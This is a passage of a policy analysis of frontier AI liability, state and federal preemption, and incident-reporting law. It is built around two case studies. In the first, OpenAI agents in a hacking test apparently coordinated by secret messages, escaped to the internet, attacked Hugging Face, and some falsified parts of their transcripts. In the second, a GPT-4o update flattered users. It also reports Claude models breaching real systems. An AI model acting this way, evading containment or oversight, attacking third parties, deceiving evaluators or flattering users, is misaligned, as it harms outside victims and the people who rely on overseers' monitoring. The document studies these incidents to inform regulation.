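Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that most viable claims end in settlements, which create no precedent. A developer could release many generations of models before learning what the law required for the first. Legislation could settle whether liability is strict, but someone would still have to work out what caused each injury. For these reasons, van der Merwe and colleagues treat liability as a supplement to regulation. Liability could fill the gap until regulation arrives and strengthen that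 regulation afterwards, since courts treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence.

### When a risk assessment becomes evidence

Disclosure laws and safety frameworks require developers to describe dangers in writing, and claimants can use those descriptions as evidence. If a company has warned that its model might help criminals, it will struggle to call such a crime unforeseeable. Claimants can use unpublished documents too. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), product liability law has long allowed claimants to use a company's safety reports and risk analyses to prove what it knew. The paper argues that having such documents also creates a duty to act on them.

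This makes it risky to record a danger and then do nothing. A company can avoid this risk by fixing the problem or by not recording it, and Casper and colleagues expect lawyers to recommend the second. A developer that keeps few records may look less guilty than a more careful competitor that found the same fault but could not fully fix it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that careful developers gain more from good records than they lose. The argument rests partly on another shipping case, in which an American court found in 1932 that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Courts can therefore demand more than an industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the risk management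 framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry some legal force. A developer that follows them and keeps the records can show a jury that it was careful. They also cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to obtain.

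Many AI companies seem to have no plan for halting an unacceptably dangerous model, although a companion document to the framework recommends one. Suggesting that they are therefore already in breach of a duty goes too far. A court might well find the lack of a plan unreasonable, but companies are meant to apply the framework as suits their needs, and nobody can win damages until the missing plan has led to an injury. The nuclear research is also only indirect evidence about AI, since juries have seen few such cases involving AI.

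Records help victims only if the victims can obtain them. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive would have given claimants access to documents about high-risk AI systems, and courts would have presumed a breach if a company refused to hand them over. The EU abandoned the proposal in 2025. Its AI Office can still demand documents from the developers of the most capable models, but Kierans and colleagues find it unclear whether injured people will be able to see such records.

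Choi explains that the law expects every developer to know what a reasonable developer would know. Once one company reports that its agents sometimes break into accounts to finish a task, its competitors will find it harder to claim that they didn't know about the risk. This weakens the advantage of staying silent, although the company that reported first has still given its own victims the best evidence.

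A warning can protect the developer by shifting blame to the user. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that when engineers can explain why a model invents court cases, the invention is a foreseeable engineering risk. The first person who can then no longer call the error unforeseeable is the lawyer who filed the invented cases without checking them. Blaming the user seems fair when the user is a lawyer, who is responsible for everything in the filing. It does not seem fair to blame a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, who has never seen the developer's warnings.

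Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaves in ways people do not expect. A developer could rebut the presumption by publishing thorough tests, and some especially open developers might get legal protection. This would change developers' incentives, because a company that had not looked for dangers would be in a worse position than one that had looked and reported what it found. A developer could still try to satisfy the court with hundreds of pages of easy tests, so Rane also wants independent testers to try the model on the full range of its real uses, with data and code that others can check.

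## The case against special duties on model developers

Disclosure laws, safety duties, voluntary promises and liability all put a burden on the company that builds the model. Some people think this is the wrong place to put it. They argue that laws against fraud, discrimination and negligence already apply when someone does harm with a model, and that extra rules for developers would cost a lot and prevent little harm. Few of them want to exempt AI from the law.

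### Rules for use

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email telling a water company's staff to reset their passwords. The request could come from the company's IT department or from a thief, and the email would be the same. The model's developer can't tell who is asking, but the water company can train its staff to check where such emails come from, and the police can pursue the thief.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argues that the real danger is access to the materials for a weapon, not the AI. He thinks training a model to behave well mostly prevents accidents, such as bad advice, and does much less to stop people who mean harm.

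Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), they propose that Congress write the rules for the national AI market and that states punish harmful uses within their borders. Their example of an acceptable state law is a New York proposal that would impose liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals.

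Use-based law, like tort law, handles some unforeseen harms well. For example, a law against fraud applies to kinds of fraud that nobody had imagined when the legislature passed it.

But sometimes a model causes harm when it has no outside user, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Hacking laws may not cover such a case, even if OpenAI counts as the user, because they generally punish people who break in on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. A month after the attack, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

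Use-based rules also fail to cover harms that no single user causes. In the Heron example, each hospital that ordered extra medicine would have acted reasonably and lawfully, and only the developer could have tested what all the copies would do together.

Rinehart points out that leading companies increasingly rely on content filters and real-time monitoring outside the model. This is a good reason for a law to consider the whole system instead of only the model, but not to exempt developers, who run many of those filters. The argument for regulating use is stronger once a developer has published a model's weights, because it can no longer control what people do with them, although it did choose to publish them.

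### Preparing for harm instead of preventing it

If nobody can prevent an unknown harm at its source, society could prepare to withstand it. If wholesalers had kept a two-month stock of essential medicines, Heron's orders would not have harmed patients, even if nobody had foreseen the rumour. The same stock would also have protected patients after a factory fire.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want this kind of resilience to become central to managing AI risk and call it "the most neglected component today". They expect models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to remain widely available. If they are right, a defence that depends on every developer being careful will fail if even one is careless. They still favour alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, as one of several defences.

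Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a longer case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species that people must contain. They think developers cannot anticipate in testing all the conditions in which people will use a model. They oppose limiting who may build or publish powerful models, partly because such limits are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

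They still support some regulation, and are much closer to the supporters of disclosure first than to people who want no duties for developers. The 2025 essay supports transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. It also calls for more technical expertise in government and for helping defenders, such as software companies, to adopt AI. Bommasani co-wrote the California report behind SB 53 and, as CSIS notes, was a vice chair of the group that worked on transparency for the European Code of Practice. In their 2026 piece, the three call for "serious reforms" of institutions and ask, for instance, how regulators could make drug testing faster.

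Supporters of developer duties can reasonably reply that developers' safeguards may be the main protection available until hospitals, water companies and public health agencies become more resilient. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and this must be true of those institutions too. They also accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a direct response to the 2025 essay, argues that good governance and progress on alignment are urgent because superintelligent AI would bring changes unlike those of earlier technologies.

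Some harms also cannot be repaired, such as the war in Kolt's example. Taxpayers and businesses like the wholesalers would pay most of the cost of resilience. If developers owed nothing, they would have less reason to avoid the accidents that everyone else was paying to withstand.

### What compliance costs

Critics also argue that duties aimed at speculative harms cost more than they save. Few estimates of the cost exist, and most are for rules that never took effect or that cover other kinds of AI. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, collected official figures and then asked chatbots to estimate costs in the role of compliance officers. He later did the same for an early, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act. Two papers on complying with AI law, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), cite the highest European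 figures.

| Who made the estimate | Rule | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Proposed quarterly reports from frontier developers under President Biden | 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 each for 15 companies |
| Peko Wan, head of a crypto payments company | The same proposal | $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company |
| Chatbots, for Rinehart | The same proposal | 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year |
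| Chatbots, for Rinehart | RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| Laurer and colleagues (2021) | EU AI Act | Up to 17% of the cost of an AI system |
| Estimates cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy* | EU AI Act | Up to €400,000 for some systems |

For a frontier developer, the American figures are tiny. California's economists valued a lawyer's time at about $101 an hour. At that rate, the highest RAISE estimate comes to about $283,000, less than 0.06% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be under 0.6% of that revenue.

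The Commerce Department's estimate might well be too low. Industry groups complained that it badly underestimated the work, and Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic". The 17% figure would matter much more to a frontier developer, but it dates from 2021, before the EU added its rules for general-purpose models.

The safety work itself also costs more than the paperwork. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said that strengthening security for training and evaluation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Perault and Ramaswamy worry that work on catastrophic risks will take staff away from ordinary safety problems that affect more people. They add that a company required to assess risks, but not benefits, may hold back a product that would have done far more good than harm. That is a fair criticism of some bills, but not of the FRONTIER Act, which weighs a model's benefits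 against its risks.

Whether the duties are worth their cost depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose they cost ten developers $10 million a year each. The duties would justify that $100 million if they lowered the annual probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by just 0.01 percentage points. For a $1 billion disaster, the reduction would have to be 10 points, which seems implausible. Critics can fairly object that nobody has shown the duties would achieve even the smaller reduction. But nobody has ruled it out, and the critics' conclusion relies on an equally uncertain guess about the risk.

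### Who can afford the rules

A start-up can't spread the cost of a compliance department over billions in sales, as a large company can. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) describes PerceptIn, a start-up that went out of business after its compliance costs exceeded $344,000 per project, more than double what it spent on research and development.

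OpenAI made the same argument against state rules in 2025, writing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb such costs. When it asked for stricter rules a year later, Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that they could protect OpenAI from competitors, though he thought the rules might still be necessary.

Supporters of developer duties reply that the current laws mostly do not apply to small companies. *SB 53 FAQs*, written when the bill's revenue threshold was only $100 million, found just two developers known to meet its tests, OpenAI and xAI. PerceptIn was not building frontier models, so these laws would not have applied to it.

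This answers the objection to SB 53 as it stands, but critics expect the rules to grow. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports OpenAI's warning that California might create the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 state environmental law that began as a simple requirement and led to long court battles over construction. Illinois has already added audits to California's approach. But lawmakers have also moved in the direction critics want, raising SB 53's threshold to $500 million before the bill passed.

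### Fifty states or one Congress

Companies dislike following different rules in different states. Fortune counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, at least 145 of which became law. A hiring tool, for example, might need one set of tests and records in California and another in New York City. Many critics therefore want federal law to override state law, which is called preemption. In testimony for the hearing "AI at a Crossroads," Adam Thierer told Congress that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the United States in its race with China, and that California and New York should not set policy for the whole country.

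The complaint is weaker for frontier models. Most of those 1,200 bills were about other uses of AI, and only three states have frontier safety laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that these laws together form "a coherent compliance regime". Some requirements differ. For example, New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California and Illinois usually allow 15 days. But a company can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

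Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted.

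Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. His group makes the same objection to the commission's statement. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but they still have to persuade a court.

Opponents of special duties can invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from excessively burdening trade between states even when Congress has passed no law. Perault and Ramaswamy think several state AI proposals might violate it. For instance, a developer in Seattle that publishes its model's weights could become liable in New York because a stranger used the model there, even if the developer's terms prohibited using it there.

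The leading recent case makes such a challenge difficult. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the burden fell on farmers in other states. The farmers could change all their operations, separate the pork meant for California, or stop selling there. A large AI company that sells access to its model has similar choices, but a developer that publishes its model's weights has fewer.

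Federal pressure may weaken state AI laws even without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not be the only reason, because the state's governor had wanted major changes since he signed the original.

In Congress, the dispute is now mainly about what would replace the state laws. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would override some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would override state laws on developing models but not on using them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state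 laws* (2026).

That draft split the supporters of developer duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful overall. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

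The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. The bill would keep a form of the preemption that many critics want, but it would also impose developer duties they oppose, and it would cover models that developers use internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

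In November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no statute overriding the state frontier laws, and neither the task force nor the trade commission's theory has produced a court ruling, so California's law remains in force. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect differing state laws to survive the election, though they think the new Congress could pass a federal standard. If Congress chooses a floor, it could be hard to decide whether a state law is more protective when it requires faster incident reports than the federal law but no audits.

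## Can a duty cover a harm that no one has named?

Congress and state legislatures alike have to write rules before anyone knows what the next harm will be. Two incidents at OpenAI show how well the current wording covers unforeseen harms. In July 2026, hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing the agents. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

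### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested its newest models' hacking ability by setting tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 exercises in breaking into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI switched off safeguards that its customers' models have, so that the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, some of which later turned out to be impossible.

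Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible and called the incident "unprecedented".

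OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had at first thought the agents wanted the answers, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents could already work out the answers but expected the scoring to check how they had got them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

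Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO".

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Mission Local points out that they did not examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of that.

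OpenAI reports that agents in training began leaving each other messages on 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the response still did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The agents built a new message board the next day.

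Anthropic reported similar accidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four cases, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so they did not have to escape from anything. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

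### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model praised users too much. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

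OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before release. OpenAI measured the model's performance in mathematics, coding and conversation. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide or health. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement by a model. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

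Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the good test results despite their unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

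### What the law counts as an incident

An incident report is a notice that a model has caused or nearly caused harm. Reporting rules seem well suited to unforeseen harms because a developer can report something it never predicted, but legislators still have to define what counts as an incident.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

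- someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

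In California, a developer that loses control of a model does not have to report it as a loss-of-control incident unless someone is hurt. Late amendments added this condition, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the limit to actual harm among several changes legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

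A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four definitions and the 24-hour rule. Otherwise, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the Act's starting date as 1 January 2027. Illinois also uses California's definitions.

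Under the European Code of Practice, developers send reports to the EU's AI Office. They have two days to report if they know or reasonably suspect that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025), and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Code also covers serious harm to a person's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and no deadline is longer than 15 days.

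According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025), the Code also requires developers who sign it to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a way to report problems. They must analyse an incident's root cause, send updates every four weeks after the first notice, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

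The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps California's four categories but would make theft of model weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports.

The table applies each rule to both cases as if it had been in force at the time.

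| Rule | Recipient and usual deadline | Hugging Face attack | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Probably not reportable, as nobody was hurt | Not reportable |
| RAISE Act, New York | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reason | Not reportable |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, 2 to 15 days | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if it seriously harmed someone's health |
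| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce, 72 hours | Yes, as a loss of control | Not reportable |

SB 53 was the only one of the American rules in force in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that neither OpenAI's attack nor similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta triggered SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

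LawAI, a legal research group, finds the answer "far from clear". The doubt comes from the deception category, the only one of the four that does not require actual harm. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool the scoring, not its safety monitoring, and that they did so during a test. But ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a state lawyer could make a respectable case that the deception category applies.

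The other answers are also uncertain. European rules apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover the research model that drove most of the attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". The term seems to fit agents that escaped from a closed environment, but Anthropic could argue that it never lost control of Claude and only connected a test to the internet by mistake.

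California's law misses the two cases for different reasons. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, so it covers the kind of attack Hugging Face suffered, but that attack did too little damage to count. The definition does not include excessive flattery, the problem with the GPT-4o update. Adding more dangers to the definition might have caught the update, but not the Hugging Face attack.

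### When a near miss should count

The injury requirement matters most in the weeks before an attack. Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been law and OpenAI's 72 hours to report had started on 20 July, when it traced the break-in to its agents. The report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly. But if the unauthorised internet access in late May had counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due around the end of May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

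Even if an official had read that report and done nothing, OpenAI's leaders would have been more likely to learn about the message board, because somebody at the company would have had to write the report and a manager would probably have had to approve it. The length of the deadline matters too. If California had counted near misses, its 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI report the 27 June alarm as late as 12 July, when the attack was already under way.

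A duty this broad could produce many false alarms. Models often cheat on tests by finding shortcuts their developers did not intend, and OpenAI acknowledges that this happens in current frontier models. If every such shortcut counted as a loss of control, developers would submit thousands of reports, and an official could easily miss a serious one, such as the report about a message board.

A narrower rule could avoid most of this by requiring a report whenever a model gets into a computer system its developer had not authorised it to use. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own internal service and Anthropic's four cases, but not a model that finds a shortcut in a spreadsheet exercise. The rule is clear because it names one kind of event, but for the same reason it would not cover flattery.

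How serious an event must be should also depend on the response it triggers. A low threshold is reasonable for a confidential report, which takes up some staff time, but a shutdown can disrupt every business that uses the model and should require a more serious event. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. The trigger does not depend on injury, which makes sense for an emergency power, but "risky" is a vague basis for ordering the shutdown of a widely used product.

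### Closed lists and open ones

With a closed list, a developer knows exactly what it must do and a court can tell whether it has done it, but the developer can also easily ignore anything not on the list. OpenAI's safety tests before the GPT-4o update were a bit like a closed list. The tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and a few sensitive subjects, so the experts' unease about the model's personality did not count as a reason to stop the release.

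The European Code's open duty would give a developer more reason to follow up that unease. The developer might have tested how the model responded to someone who was angry, or who wanted to stop taking medication, and found the problem in an afternoon. But an open duty is hard to enforce. A regulator would have to show that the developer should have recognised "slightly off" as a possible risk to public health, and the developer would point to its good test results. A nervous company might also write up hundreds of far-fetched risks to protect itself.

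A law could combine short reporting deadlines for a closed list of events with a wider duty to search for risks before release. The wider duty would be vague, but an official could at least check whether the developer had recorded and answered its testers' concerns.

Even an open-ended list of harms helps only if the developer has to consult it. Laws on new releases may not apply to small updates, and OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle", though it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". SB 53 lets a large developer set criteria in its own framework for when a changed model needs a new release report. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A change to a model's personality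 would probably not qualify.

California's single-incident test leaves out bad medical advice given to one person at a time, and it would leave out flattery even if flattery were on the list. Suppose a flattering model led one user in a million to seriously injure themselves. Among 500 million users, that would be 500 people, ten times the number in the state's definition of catastrophic risk, but each injury would be a separate incident.

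### Triggers based on ability

A rule can require action as soon as a model is able to do something dangerous, rather than after an incident. Many safety frameworks already work this way. Less than a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

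Developers can set such a trigger without guessing whom the model might attack or why, but someone must first have named the ability and designed a test for it. The trigger would also have been useless against the GPT-4o update, because any chatbot can flatter people and the problem was that this one did so too readily.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents attacked during the test that was meant to measure their ability to attack. A rule that requires stronger security only after a model has failed such a test would have applied too late. The developer has to secure the test in case the model is more capable than expected.

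This precaution will often turn out to be unnecessary, and it slows development. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while the company ran smaller experiments and checked its safeguards. If those checks find nothing wrong, the company will have lost weeks or months guarding against a danger that did not exist.

### Monitoring, and what to do about an alarm

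Monitoring requires less foresight than any of these rules. OpenAI identified the GPT-4o problem within two days of completing the release by watching how people used the model and reading their complaints. A serious drawback is that the users were effectively the test subjects. OpenAI could also fix the problem only because it still controlled the model.

Monitoring also has to cover work inside the company. OpenAI had tools that read its models' written reasoning for signs of problems, but it did not run them on the July tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because by then OpenAI had tuned at least some of its monitors to the behaviour it was looking for, and a developer cannot do that for behaviour it has not foreseen.

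An alarm also achieves nothing if staff investigate it but let the activity continue, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

This rule comes closer than anything in the statutes to covering a harm that nobody has named. Staff only have to admit that they can't explain what the agents are doing, without predicting what damage might follow. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI made a similar commitment to block launches because of testers' impressions, even if the measurements look good. If it had done so in April 2025, the update would have waited until someone had worked out what felt wrong.

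The disruption caused by pausing work after each severe alert depends on how often the alarm is false. If a company gets 40 severe alerts a week and only one is real, two-hour pauses for the false alarms would interrupt 78 hours of work. Staff might also start routinely clearing alerts without checking them properly, and dismiss the real one too. A regulator would therefore want to know how many alerts staff had dismissed and why, as well as whether the company had a rule.

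The 30-minute limit is currently OpenAI's own policy. California could enforce it under SB 53 if OpenAI wrote it into its safety framework, but nothing requires the company to do that.

### Whether anyone had warned of it

Both cases involved kinds of harm that people had already thought of. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers had warned for years of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and that people often dismissed them as alarmist. According to KQED, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". California had included both cyberattacks and loss of control in a statute ten months earlier.

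The details did surprise people who knew the subject well. One of the three outside investigators wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describing "an absolutely wild incident". People had expected this kind of harm, in which an AI agent attacks a company, but had misjudged how soon it might happen. Far fewer seem to have expected hundreds of agents, each meant to be working alone, to organise an attack over a test score that the attack could not improve.

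OpenAI had more warning than the public did. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states wrote to the company that it had been "on notice of the risks". They cited reports that an agent had left notes explaining how to get free of OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The letter is an accusation based on news stories, but OpenAI's later account supports its main point, since staff had seen warning signs in May and June. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response, and that admission may matter in California's lawsuit.

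The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop all such hacking tests until it could show that it could run them safely. Their demand is understandable, but developers run these tests to discover dangerous abilities before the public does. Making the tests safer is a much better way to reduce unforeseen harm than a long halt, which would leave OpenAI knowing less about its next model.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Nobody seems to have predicted that the combination of changes in the release would make the model sycophantic. But the company had already named the harm, and it lacked a test for it that could delay the release.

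These cases are therefore better evidence about neglected warnings than about wholly new kinds of harm. In both, a few people inside the company noticed something odd, but the company's procedures let others carry on. A legal duty to record such observations, report them to someone with authority and pause work until someone has explained them would have had a good chance of helping. It might also help with a new kind of harm, but only if that harm gave some sign before it became serious, which is not guaranteed.

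Developers can also learn from each other's surprises if someone investigates them properly. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to determine whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a smaller one might establish the basic facts first. A root cause investigation of the Hugging Face attack would have to examine the training runs in May, which the outside researchers did not cover.

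## Do safety disclosures tell outsiders what they need to know?

People outside a company can judge its safety work only if it publishes enough for them to disagree with it. A useful disclosure includes a claim that could turn out to be false, the evidence for it, and enough detail about how the developer got that evidence for someone else to check it. For example, a developer might report that ten chemists spent two weeks trying to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, that all of them failed, and which methods they tried. Other chemists could then try different methods. To judge the risk of unforeseen harms, readers also need to know what the developer didn't examine.

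Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, does well at telling outsiders some of what they need to know. It covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, at length. Anthropic divides its argument into eight numbered claims and acknowledges several ways the argument could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. One of the claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic gives reasons for this, but one reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.01%, and almost nothing short of finding such a model would show that either was wrong.

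Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks this problem affects the whole industry. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore thinks producing much more concrete evidence is more urgent than auditing the existing claims. This seems right, since an auditor can't give a precise answer about a vague claim.

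### Grades for what companies publish

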